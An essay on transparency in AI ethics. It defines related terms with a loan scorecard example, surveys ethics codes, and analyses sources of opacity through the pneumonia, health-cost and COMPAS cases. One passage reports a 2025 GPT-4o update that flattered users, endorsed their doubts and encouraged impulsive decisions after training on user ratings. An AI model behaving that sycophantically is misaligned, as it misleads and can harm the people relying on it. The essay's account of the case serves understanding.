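# Transparency as a principle of AI ethics: opaque systems, their remedies, and whether transparency matters only as a means

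## What transparency asks for and what the related words mean

Transparency is the principle in artificial intelligence (AI) ethics that people should be able to get and understand what they need to know about an AI system: whether one is in use, what it can and cannot do, how it works, or why it gave a particular result. Governments, companies, professional associations and international organisations have published several hundred codes of ethics for AI, most of them since 2016, and few principles appear in them as often as transparency.

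AI ethics codes disagree on what "transparency" covers. A bank can tell every customer that a computer scores loan applications and still keep the scoring method secret. Whether that bank counts as transparent depends on who is asking and what they need the information for.

### Trained models and black boxes

A model, in this field, is a mathematical procedure that turns an input into an output. Take a bank that scores loan applications with a short formula, a scorecard:

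score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 10 × years in the job

Income and debt are in thousands, and the bank approves any application that scores at least 100. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and three years in the job scores 80 − 30 + 30 = 80, so the bank refuses the loan. The numbers 2, −3 and 10 are the model's parameters, which set how much each input counts.

A bank employee could choose those numbers by judgement, or the bank could obtain them by training. In training, a computer starts from arbitrary values, applies the formula to thousands of past loans, and measures how badly the scores match the record of who repaid. It then shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until further shifts stop helping. The formula with its final numbers is a trained model. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, describes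 this as the reverse of classical programming, because people used to write the rules and let the computer apply them, whereas in machine learning people supply the data and the computer produces the rules. When a person has written the rules, another person can in principle read them and work out the result.

The scorecard has three parameters, while the neural networks behind current chatbots have billions, arranged in many layers. The numbers that pass between layers carry no labels such as "income" or "debt", so an engineer can print out every one and still not know why the network gave its answer. Such a system is called a black box, because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot see, or cannot understand, how it gets from one to the other. The three-parameter scorecard is also a black box to the applicant if the bank keeps the formula secret. Opacity, the lack of transparency,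 can come from secrecy or the reader's lack of expertise as well as from the nature of the system.

### The neighbouring words, tried on the scorecard

A system is transparent to an audience when that audience can get and understand the information about the system that it needs for a given purpose. Writers often use several related words interchangeably with "transparency", but the refused applicant would get something quite different under each.

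| Term | Meaning | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Telling people facts about a system, including that AI is in use at all | A notice that a scoring formula took part in the decision |
| Openness | Readiness to release material about a system to outsiders | Whatever the bank chooses to publish, useful or not |
| Interpretability | The degree to which people can understand a model's inner workings | A formula to follow with pencil and paper |
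| Explainability | The degree to which people can give reasons for a model's outputs, by whatever method | "You scored 80 and needed 100; your debt cost you 30 points" |
| Auditability | The property of a system and its records that lets a qualified outsider check claims about it | Nothing in hand, but an examiner can recompute the 80 from stored records |

The scorecard is explainable because it is interpretable: anyone who can read the formula can give the reasons for a decision. If the bank replaces the formula with a large neural network, it loses interpretability but can still offer explanations. Nobody can read the reasons off the network's parameters, but the bank can run a second program that estimates which inputs mattered and reports that debt counted most heavily against the applicant. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the output,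 and it may not match how the output arose.

The usefulness of openness similarly depends on a model's size. AI companies that release "open weights" publish a model's trained parameters, often without the training data or the training code. If the bank did this, the applicant would have the numbers 2, −3 and 10 and could calculate the score, but couldn't find out which past loans the numbers came from. If the model were a network with billions of parameters, releasing them would be practically useless to the applicant, though a laboratory with the right equipment could learn a good deal from them.

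An applicant who sees the whole formula can tell that each thousand of debt lowers the score by three points, but can still ask why it is three, or why years in the job should count at all. The bank uses years in the job as a proxy, a measured variable that stands in for what the decision should depend on, here the ability to keep up repayments. Someone who moved to a better job last month scores worse on the proxy without being a worse risk. Even a perfectly interpretable scorecard can lack justifiability, which is a system's ability to help people understand why a decision is correct, as distinct from how the system reached it. Contestability is the ability of the person affected to challenge a decision effectively. Walmsley points out that a person need not know exactly how a decision came about to challenge it as mistaken or unfair. An applicant with proof of a higher income and a right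 of appeal can contest the refusal without seeing the formula.

Other sources define these terms differently enough to mislead readers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its 2023 framework for managing AI risk, ties explainability to the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and interpretability to the meaning of its output in context, nearly the reverse of the table. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) limits disclosure to making it explicit that an AI system is in use. It also separates understandability, the extent to which users can follow an explanation, from explicability, the absence of vagueness in it. For example, "Your score reflects your financial profile" would be understandable but too vague to count as explicable.

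Walmsley makes a different distinction, between outward and functional transparency. Outward transparency concerns the relation between a system and the people around it, including whether its makers are honest about their aims, what it can do, and the fact that a machine is answering. Functional transparency concerns the system's inner workings, either in a single decision or in general. With the scorecard, anyone who knows how it works in general can explain a particular decision by arithmetic. With a more complicated system, a bank might be able to say that one applicant failed because of a very large debt, but not how the system weighs debt across all applicants. Walmsley separates outward from functional transparency because honesty is enough to achieve the first, while the second may be very hard or impossible to achieve with machine learning.

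### Visible to inspection, or unnoticed in use

The word "transparent" also has two nearly opposite senses. Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, observe that in business ethics and information ethics it refers to the visibility of information, while computer scientists more often use it for a process the user does not notice. For example, a network engineer who says a backup runs transparently means that users don't notice it running.

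Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, describe the contrast as one between seeing into a technology and seeing through it. A skilled driver following Google Maps attends to the road and not to the interface, as safety requires while the car is moving. The same driver, planning the trip the evening before, may want to know why the program prefers one route and how to change its priorities. A product can serve both needs at different times, or only one of them. On their account, the algorithm that ranked posts on Facebook was so easy to use that people forgot it was there, but it gave them very little insight into why they saw particular posts.

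If the loan officer's screen shows only a green or red light, the scorecard is transparent in the engineer's sense, because the officer can work quickly and without friction. But the officer then has no occasion to notice that an applicant fell short because of a recent job change. Codes of AI ethics call for systems that are open to inspection, so a product team that calls its system "transparent to the user" may be describing what the codes object to. From here on, "transparency" means openness to inspection.

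Andrada and colleagues extend transparency beyond algorithms and data to a system's material side, such as its energy use and the labour behind its hardware, and to its effects on users, such as a driver's declining ability to navigate without help. An environmental regulator might want to know how much energy a bank's computers use, but an applicant would have little use for that information.

### Transparent to whom, and for what

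Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, who write on the ethics of technology, build this dependence on the asker into their definition. They define transparency about an object as existing when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to an audience, and is sufficient for that audience's purpose. On this definition, a claim that a system is transparent is incomplete unless it names an audience and a purpose.

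Each condition can fail separately. Information is unavailable if it doesn't exist, for example because the bank never recorded which version of the formula it used in March. Information that exists can still be inaccessible, because the bank refuses to hand it over or puts it in a footnote that no search will find. Accessible information can be too technical for the reader, like a file of parameters that a statistician would understand but most applicants wouldn't. Information can also be clear but irrelevant, like a well-written page on the history of credit scoring.

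Defining transparency as a state of affairs also separates it from openness, which is an attitude of the people who hold the information. A leak can make a secretive bank's scorecard transparent. A bank that releases ten thousand unsorted documents is open, but its customers may learn nothing from them.

For the applicant, X is one refusal, and the purpose is to decide whether to contest it or apply again later. Sufficient information consists of the score of 80, the threshold of 100, the three inputs with the values the bank used, and their effect on the score. The applicant does not need the records of past borrowers. If the applicant sees a recorded debt of 10 but knows that the true figure is 3, they can work out that the correct score is 80 − 9 + 30 = 101 and that the bank should have approved the loan. An applicant whose figures are all correct can see that two more years in the job,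 or an income of 50, would raise the score to the threshold.

The loan officer has to decide when to rely on the score and when to pass a case to a colleague. Here X is now the scorecard as a tool. The officer needs to know how often approved borrowers default, for which kinds of applicant the score is unreliable, and what it ignores, such as savings. Knowing the formula would help less than knowing that the bank derived it from data on salaried employees and that it works poorly for the self-employed.

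To check for unlawful discrimination, a regulator has to examine the scorecard and how the bank uses it across all applicants, because a single refusal is not enough evidence. The regulator needs the formula, the data behind its parameters, approval and default rates for different groups, and records showing that the bank applied the formula it says it applied. Much of this would be useless to the applicant, and some of it, such as other customers' files, the applicant should not see. The bank could therefore satisfy the regulator completely without informing the applicant, or vice versa.

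### How the principle spread

In the best-known count of AI ethics codes, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found transparency in 73 of 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. No principle appeared in all 84. The count is now mainly of historical interest. It included no national document from Africa or South America, and it predates the chatbots that most people now think of as AI.

In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) tracked transparency across 200 guidelines from 37 countries. It was not among the ten most frequent principles in the 2014 documents, but by 2018, the year that produced 61 of the 200, it was the most frequent. They suggest that well-publicised cases contributed to such shifts of attention, including the 2016 reporting on racial disparities in a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, but they did not test this. Of the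 government documents, 89.5 per cent called for transparency.

A more recent analysis, *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, also covers 200 guidelines, from 2014 to 2022, and ranks transparency first at 82.5 per cent and reliability second at 78. Corrêa and colleagues had reported the same 78 per cent for reliability, with the same number of documents and principles, so the two counts probably rest on largely the same material and should not be treated as independent. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) extends to 2025 and covers 54 declarations, all coded by a single researcher. All the European national declarations include transparency, as do three-quarters of the Asian ones. Among nine texts from global actors such as the OECD and the G7, the share is only 40 to 60 per cent.

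Part of the apparent decline in that last figure may come from how the reviews grouped terms. Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure all as transparency, whereas *Ethics Without Teeth?* lists explainability and interpretability separately. Rankings vary for a similar reason. Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), who assembled 436 charters for *Mapping AI Ethics*, note that transparency comes first in some earlier reviews and privacy in others. Still, *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) tabulates reviews of between 27 and 93 documents, and transparency is among the shared principles in every review.

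Users seem to agree partly with the drafters. Carroll and colleagues had 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia choose between AI systems that differed in the ethical principles they met. Overall, participants most favoured privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency, but the largest group, 47 per cent, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

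AI ethics codes share the word "transparency" but differ on what it requires. Jobin and colleagues found that some codes called for developers to disclose source code, while others called for disclosure of the system's limitations, the use of data, the person responsible or the money invested. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of the principles as a group, saying that the codes converged on a list but not on how to put any item into practice.

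### What the international texts want it for

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Its principle of transparency and explainability asks those who build and run AI systems to provide meaningful information suited to the context. This information should give people a general understanding of AI systems, including their limitations, and let them know when they are dealing with one, including at work. Where feasible and useful, people affected by an output should get plain information about the data, factors and logic behind it. People harmed by an output should get enough information to challenge it.

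The recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021 is more political. It treats transparency and explainability as often necessary for respecting human rights, and connects them with liability law, fair trial, democratic governance and public trust. It also lets states weigh them against privacy, safety and security, so the right amount of transparency varies with the case.

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission made transparency one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The group wanted traceable systems, explanations fitted to the person concerned, and notice to people that they are dealing with a machine. Andrada and colleagues object that the group never defined transparency. The introductory recitals of the 2024 AI Act keep much of this, covering traceability, explainability, awareness that one is dealing with AI, information for the organisations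 that deploy a system about what it can do, and information for affected people about their rights. The Act's operative article on high-risk systems aims more narrowly to ensure that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. In the bank example, that article mainly concerns the loan officer, while the OECD's wording on challenging an output concerns the applicant.

Other bodies address additional audiences. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance calls for AI processes and decisions that users can understand, according to the summary in *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents documentation and transparency mainly as aids to outside scrutiny and to managing the risks of general-purpose AI, which is closer to the regulator's interest. Sebastião and Dias (2025), in *AI Transparency*,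 compared Chinese, American, European and OECD frameworks and found that their language and priorities varied with political, economic and cultural setting.

These purposes can conflict. A bank that wants trust has a reason to publish a reassuring leaflet, but a regulator that wants to prevent harm needs the error rates. Publishing those may well lower trust, sometimes deservedly. In the documents that Jobin and colleagues read, the main reason given for transparency was to reduce harm and improve AI. Legal benefits and trust came next, and democratic participation appeared in only a few documents.

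A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it helps bring about, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. Turilli and Floridi class transparency as a condition that can help or hinder ethical principles, not as an ethical principle itself. The explanation that lets the applicant correct a wrong debt figure has instrumental value. But if the figures were all correct and the applicant could do nothing with the explanation, the refusal would stand, and the explanation would be worth having only if it had intrinsic value.

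## Finding out why a system is opaque and what that endangers

A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused them and gets no useful answer may have run into any of several obstacles. A remedy for one obstacle can be useless against another, so the bank has to find out what makes the system opaque before it chooses a remedy.

### Secrecy, missing expertise and scale

Much of the literature starts from three causes of opacity that Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016): a company or state keeps the system secret, the people looking at it lack the technical skill to read it, or machine learning at scale works in a way that does not match human reasoning.

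We can tell these apart by imagining that a court orders the bank's best engineer to explain the refusal to the applicant. If the engineer does so and the applicant understands, the only obstacle was secrecy. If the explanation is correct but the applicant can't understand it, the obstacle is the applicant's lack of expertise. If the engineer has full access to the model and tries hard but still can't explain the refusal, the obstacle is the model itself.

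In *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about secrecy in credit scoring, internet search and finance, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale distinguishes real secrecy, legal secrecy and obfuscation. Real secrecy puts a barrier, such as a password, in front of information. Legal secrecy obliges the people who know the information to keep it confidential. Obfuscation hides it by other means, such as burying it in a mass of other material. A court order or a disclosure law can overcome a password or a duty of confidence. Either may make obfuscation worse, because a bank can comply by handing over thousands more documents. Disclosure need not be public. Banks fear that rivals would copy a published scoring formula and that applicants would game it, but a regulator can avoid both problems by inspecting the formula in confidence.

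Disclosing more about a system does not help people who lack the expertise to understand it. An applicant who can't read code needs a plain-language explanation or an adviser who can read the code for them, and a loan officer may need training.

A model can be too large for even its developers to understand. Publishing it or educating the public does not solve this problem. The bank can replace the model with a simpler one, use methods that approximate the reasons for its decisions, or test its behaviour from outside.

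A system can be opaque for several reasons at once. If a bank keeps a large neural network secret, a court can order the bank to disclose it, but the network will still be too large for an applicant to understand. Lawyers should find out whether anyone will be able to interpret a model's parameters before they spend years fighting to get them.

### Reading four numbers and reading a million

The scorecard consists of four numbers: the parameters 2, −3 and 10, and the threshold of 100. Suppose the bank replaces it with a small neural network that takes in 100 facts about each applicant, passes them through two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and gives a single score. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result. In many networks, it first replaces any negative result with zero. The weights and constants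 are the network's parameters.

| Layer | Weights | Constants | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| Second hidden layer | 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Output | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| Total | 1,101,000 | 2,001 | 1,103,001 |

This network is tiny by current standards. The bank could give the applicant all of it on about 1,100 sheets of paper, with a thousand numbers on each.

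The applicant would look for the number that gives the effect of debt on the score. In the scorecard that number is −3 for everyone. In the network, debt has 1,000 weights, one for each unit in the first hidden layer, and each of those units feeds all 1,000 units in the next. There are therefore a million paths from debt to the score, and which of them are active depends on the rest of the application. Take one unit that computes 2 × debt − income and passes on zero if the result is negative. For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, both in thousands, the result is 20 − 40 = −20, so the unit passes on zero, and another thousand of debt would not change that. For an applicant with the same debt and an income of 15, the unit passes on 5, and another thousand of debt would raise that to 7. The weight on debt is 2 in both cases. Because the effect of debt varies with the rest of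 the application, no number on the 1,100 sheets gives it.

Working through the calculation doesn't help either. One decision takes 1,101,000 multiplications. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each and worked eight hours a day would finish in about 382 days, with the computer's score and a complete record of the calculation. The clerk still could not say whether the debt, the income or some combination of the two decided the score. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, makes this point about networks that classify images. An observer could trace every artificial neuron's response to a picture and still be unable to say how much each neuron contributed, or why the network classified the picture correctly. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it.

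An engineer can learn more by changing the debt figure entered for the applicant and running the network again, and some researchers now interpret parts of a network's internal workings directly. Both approaches require work beyond disclosing the parameters.

### What a person would have to know

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity while writing about computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. What counts as relevant varies, since one reader of a mathematical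 proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

The scorecard is opaque to the applicant, but would stop being so if the bank published it. A simulation with billions of steps is opaque to everyone, because no human could examine and justify every step. Humphreys thinks this kind of opacity is new in science. Before the 1940s, researchers could not automate the path from theory to result in a way that made parts of it inaccessible to everyone.

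"All of the relevant elements" is a demanding standard, and a credit card applicant doesn't need to know what happened in each memory chip. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, favours a version by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, in which a process is opaque to people who cannot access or survey the steps of its justification. Müller argues that someone who asks why a bank rejected their application wants a justification rather than a causal history. He asks only for as much justification as the stakes warrant, with more for a court ruling than for a restaurant recommendation.

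Creel agrees with Humphreys that complex computation will stay partly opaque, but thinks he is wrong to stress speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for a person to follow, yet anyone can check it afterwards from the records. The difficulty comes from size and complexity, which would remain even if the machine ran more slowly.

It also matters whether the opacity is permanent. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish systems that people could understand in principle, but not in practice, from those that are opaque in principle. The practical limits include the number of connections and the pace of retraining, since a developer may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it. More staff, better tools or a slower release schedule could ease these limits. Their reasons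 for opacity in principle include systems that rewrite their own programs while running and mathematics that nobody knows yet. The second reason is weaker than "in principle" suggests, because someone may yet discover the mathematics. A developer who says that nobody can explain a model should have to say whether explaining it is impossible, impractical or just not yet done.

### The rule, the code and the run

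Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and asks what a competent person with full access to a system might still not know. That person might lack knowledge at any of three levels: the algorithm, the code that implements it, and a particular run of that code on particular hardware and data. Creel calls knowledge of the algorithm "functional transparency", a narrower use of the term than Walmsley's, which covers a system's inner workings in general. Knowledge at one level does not guarantee knowledge at another, so a remedy has to address the level where the fault may lie.

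The algorithm is the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can state the scorecard's rule in a line. The loan network's engineers know the procedure that trained it but not the rule that the training produced. Programs that people write by hand can also have this problem. Climate scientists, for example, join many smaller models and patch them until they work, and patches added without a theoretical reason make the overall rule harder to state. The remedies are a simpler model or a sound approximation of the complicated one. Publishing the source code does little to reveal the rule, since a neural network's code consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add.

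At the level of code, a program can contain a mistake even when the rule it carries out is clear. Creel reports that cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that the field had not noticed. A bank could likewise publish a sensible formula but use a program that treats monthly income as yearly income. Studying the formula can't expose this kind of fault, because the formula is correct, but people can find it with access to the code, a map of how its parts fit together, or a second program written independently.

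A particular run can go wrong even when the rule and the code are sound. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data, so engineers fit hardware that detects and repairs the flips. At a bank, a more likely fault is that someone enters a debt of 3 as 10. To find such a fault, the bank needs a log that records each run's inputs, the model version and the machine that ran it, because studying the model alone won't reveal what went wrong in a particular run.

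### Deep opacity

Müller sorts opacity by who could overcome it. In shallow opacity, the people affected don't know why a system gave its output, but the institution that runs it could find out. In standard opacity, the usual black box problem, the experts don't know either. Müller adds deep opacity, which concerns data and which no expert could remove.

Suppose the bank releases its records of past loans, with the names removed, so that researchers can check the scorecard. A borrower asks whether anyone could learn from the file that she once missed three payments. An expert can tell her what today's methods would reveal, but not what future methods would reveal or what someone could learn by combining the file with one that doesn't exist yet. A single rare detail, such as an unusual nationality, may be enough to identify her. This problem doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it applies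 to the records behind a three-parameter scorecard as well as those behind a chatbot. Müller concludes that people in her position cannot give informed consent to the use of their data, because nobody can inform them of its main implications.

Disclosing the records creates the exposure here, and interpretability does not help. The remedy is to hold less identifiable data. In one method that Müller describes, a coin toss decides whether each respondent answers truthfully or at random. Suppose that 35 per cent of a large sample say they have missed a payment. Half of the sample answered at random, and half of those said yes, which accounts for 25 of the 35 points. The other 10 points came from the half who told the truth, so about 20 per cent of people have missed a payment, but no individual's "yes" shows that they did.

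These methods, known as differential privacy, put a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person from the output, even with techniques nobody has invented yet. This narrows Müller's claim that nobody can know what data might reveal. The claim holds for records that a bank stores unaltered, but with enough added noise, an expert can state a limit in advance.

### Errors that opacity hides

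Opacity alone is not a harm. If a network that assesses loan applications made no mistakes and treated everyone fairly, applicants might resent not understanding it, but they would not get worse decisions as a result. To judge a remedy's value, one has to know whether the opacity caused the harm or kept people from noticing it.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large medical project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The aim was for hospitals to admit those patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. The project measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranked a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. On one dataset the networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each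 factor a single weight.

Researchers had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, and one of these rules said that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The rule matched the records because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A model that used this pattern to choose whom to treat at home would have sent home some of the people in most danger. Tests on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the error, because the pattern held there too and learning it would have improved a network's score.

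The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, and knew of ways to correct it. They decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For instance, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment, which would have made their risk look low in the data. The team instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same misleading pattern about asthma but let them change the weight by hand.

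This was a near miss, and no patient came to harm. The error came from the way hospitals had treated past patients, but an opaque model would have hidden it. Even with a readable rule, someone with medical knowledge had to look at it and see that it was dangerous. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on data from the project, it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Reading the model let them spot these patterns but not establish why they occurred. They suspected the same cause and left the question for further investigation.

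The second case did affect patients. American health systems use commercial programs to select patients with complex needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such programs cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these programs using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to qualify.

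The disparity arose because the program predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its users treated as a proxy for need. Because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The program could predict costs accurately and still be unfair. Learning that it predicted costs was a quicker way to find this fault than getting an exact account of how it weighed each input. The proxy caused the harm, but secrecy usually keeps outsiders from finding such a fault. Obermeyer and colleagues note that outside researchers can often show that a disparity exists, but can only guess at its cause without the training data, the prediction method and the quantity that the developers chose to predict. Obermeyer's team had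 this information and could trace the disparity to its source. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that opacity makes bias worse, and that policy has to deal with the two together.

A 2025 case shows the same thing with a far larger model, and there no outsider could be blamed for a lack of access. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, its standard tests looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed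 to like it. Some expert testers said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide the release specifically measured flattery.

A thumbs-up is a proxy for a good answer, much as spending is a proxy for illness. OpenAI's engineers had every parameter of the model but could not tell from them that it would flatter people, so the opacity here came from scale. The flattery came from the training, not from the opacity. A suitable test could have revealed the problem without anyone understanding how the model worked internally, so the lack of one is at least as much to blame as the opacity. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance, but its account does not show how many people were harmed.

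Whether a hidden error harms anyone also depends on what checks the output before it is acted on. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose opaque program flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard looks at the video and sees no weapon, nothing further happens. If the same program controls a weapon that fires by itself, the mistake kills someone. Since nobody knows what causes the program's errors, nobody can set it in advance to avoid the situations that produce them. Opacity makes a human check more necessary, but also harder when the person has nothing like a video to compare the output with.

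### Secrecy that blocks a challenge

In the health-spending case, secrecy delayed the discovery of a wrong that would have existed anyway. In a courtroom, secrecy can itself cause harm. American courts use a program called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker kept how it weighs its inputs a trade secret. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite it as a black box that results from restricted access rather than complexity, since its documentation indicates that the program is not especially complicated.

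Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge referred to his high COMPAS risk scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not challenge the scientific validity of a score whose method was secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that courts may consider such a score as long as it does not decide the sentence. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the tool's limitations, including that the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors.

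It is hard to show that the secrecy lengthened Loomis's sentence, because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. The case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, is clearer. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that after the parole board turned him down, Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the answers behind his COMPAS score. The loan applicant with a wrongly recorded debt could use the formula to show that the score should have been 101. Rodríguez knew the right answer but didn't have the formula, so he couldn't show how much the mistake mattered.

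Secrecy did not cause someone to enter a wrong answer, but it took away the means of proving that answer's effect. For a person whose liberty depends on the score, that is a harm even if the score later turns out to be right. The remedy is disclosure, if necessary only to the defence and under a court's protection. A method for explaining neural networks would not address this problem.

Disclosing the formula would not settle every complaint about such scores. Creel points out that many of them rely on the number of previous arrests. In a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, that number brings a racial bias into sentencing. Defendants could not find this bias by examining the algorithm or the code. They would have to know how the police produced the data. Outsiders can also find some problems without the formula by doing a simple audit, as journalists did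 in 2016 when they compared COMPAS scores with later arrests.

### Felt trust and warranted trust

People who warn that opaque AI undermines trust may mean felt trust, which is a person's readiness to rely on a system, or warranted trust, which is reliance backed by good evidence that the system will do what the person relies on it to do. Each can exist without the other. Creel reports that doctors distrust and avoid diagnostic tools that give no reasons, even tools that researchers have shown to reduce error. The health systems that used spending to find the sickest patients trusted that method without good evidence that it would work.

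Policy documents often treat the two as the same. The European Commission's expert group defined trust as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, objects that the group took this definition from a single earlier work without developing it. A further problem is that a bank's customers could hold every one of those beliefs and be wrong about the bank, so a survey that found high trust in this sense would not show whether the scorecard works.

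Wood also separates performance trust, that a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, that it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system may hit enemy vehicles every time without factoring in the civilians standing next to them. Low default rates among approved borrowers can justify a loan officer's performance trust in the scorecard, but they do not show an applicant that the bank is honest about what it does with the data or that it chose its three inputs fairly.

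The effect of opacity on felt trust varies. It put the doctors off but did not reduce the health systems' confidence. It threatens warranted trust more directly, because it removes the evidence people get by inspecting how a system works, though other kinds of evidence remain. Doboszewski and Elder note that scientists came to trust instruments such as microscopes without fully understanding how they worked. They argue that astronomers may use opaque machine learning to reconstruct images of black holes, but only where other methods can independently check the results. Whether a good record alone can warrant trust, without any understanding of the system, is a separate dispute.

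How much opacity reduces our reason to trust a system depends on where the opacity comes from. Outsiders with unrestricted access to a neural network with a million parameters can't read it, but they can run ten thousand invented loan applications through it and see how it treats the self-employed. If a company keeps a short formula secret and lets nobody test it, outsiders have less reason to trust the formula than the network, even though they could understand the formula in a minute if they saw it.

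## Settling the purpose: the argument that transparency is only a means

A bank that has found out why its scoring system is opaque still has to decide what to reveal and to whom, and it can't decide that without knowing what the information is for. Several philosophers hold that transparency is only ever worth having for what it helps to bring about. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some disclosures about a system make no ethical difference, and some do harm.
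2. When a disclosure is worth making, its whole worth comes from what it does for something else, such as safety, fairness, accountability or privacy.
3. A thing whose whole worth comes from what it does for something else has only instrumental value.
4. Therefore transparency has only instrumental value.
5. If another method serves a purpose at least as well as transparency does, that purpose gives nobody a reason to insist on transparency.
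6. Therefore anyone who demands transparency has to say what it is for, and others may meet the demand in a different way if that way serves the purpose as well.

### Helping and hindering other principles

Turilli and Floridi call transparency a "pro-ethical condition", meaning that it can help or hinder ethical principles but isn't one itself. They say these principles relate to information in two ways. Accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent *depend* on it. For example, when Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to blow out in 2001, the recall could protect only drivers who heard about it. Privacy, anonymity, freedom of expression and copyright *regulate* information by limiting who may see it and what they may do with it.

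Disclosure can support both groups of principles. News of the recall serves safety, and a consent form that tells patients who will see their records serves privacy. False, partial or excessive disclosure can damage the same principles. A single disclosure can also do both good and harm. Opening medical records to researchers, for example, may save lives but expose patients to fraud. Turilli and Floridi add that publishers should explain how they produced their information. If a bank reports that 2 per cent of its approved borrowers default, a regulator can't judge the figure without knowing whether the bank counted borrowers who were three months late as having defaulted.

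They deny that transparency is a principle in itself because it can be ethically neutral. A computer that tells its user about new e-mail discloses information, but this usually leaves nobody better or worse off in any ethically relevant way. This alone does not show that transparency isn't a principle. Honesty may be a principle in its own right, even though someone who remarks that it is raining tells the truth about something of no ethical importance.

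Turilli and Floridi could close the gap in their argument by adding that a genuine principle matters ethically in every instance, but the remark about the rain counts against that. They could instead add the second premise above, that whenever disclosure matters, it matters only through its effect on other things. The conclusion would then follow without the e-mail example, but the new premise needs its own support. The tyre recall is consistent with this premise but doesn't prove it. Proving it would require going through the reasons people give for wanting transparency and showing that each is really a reason for wanting something else.

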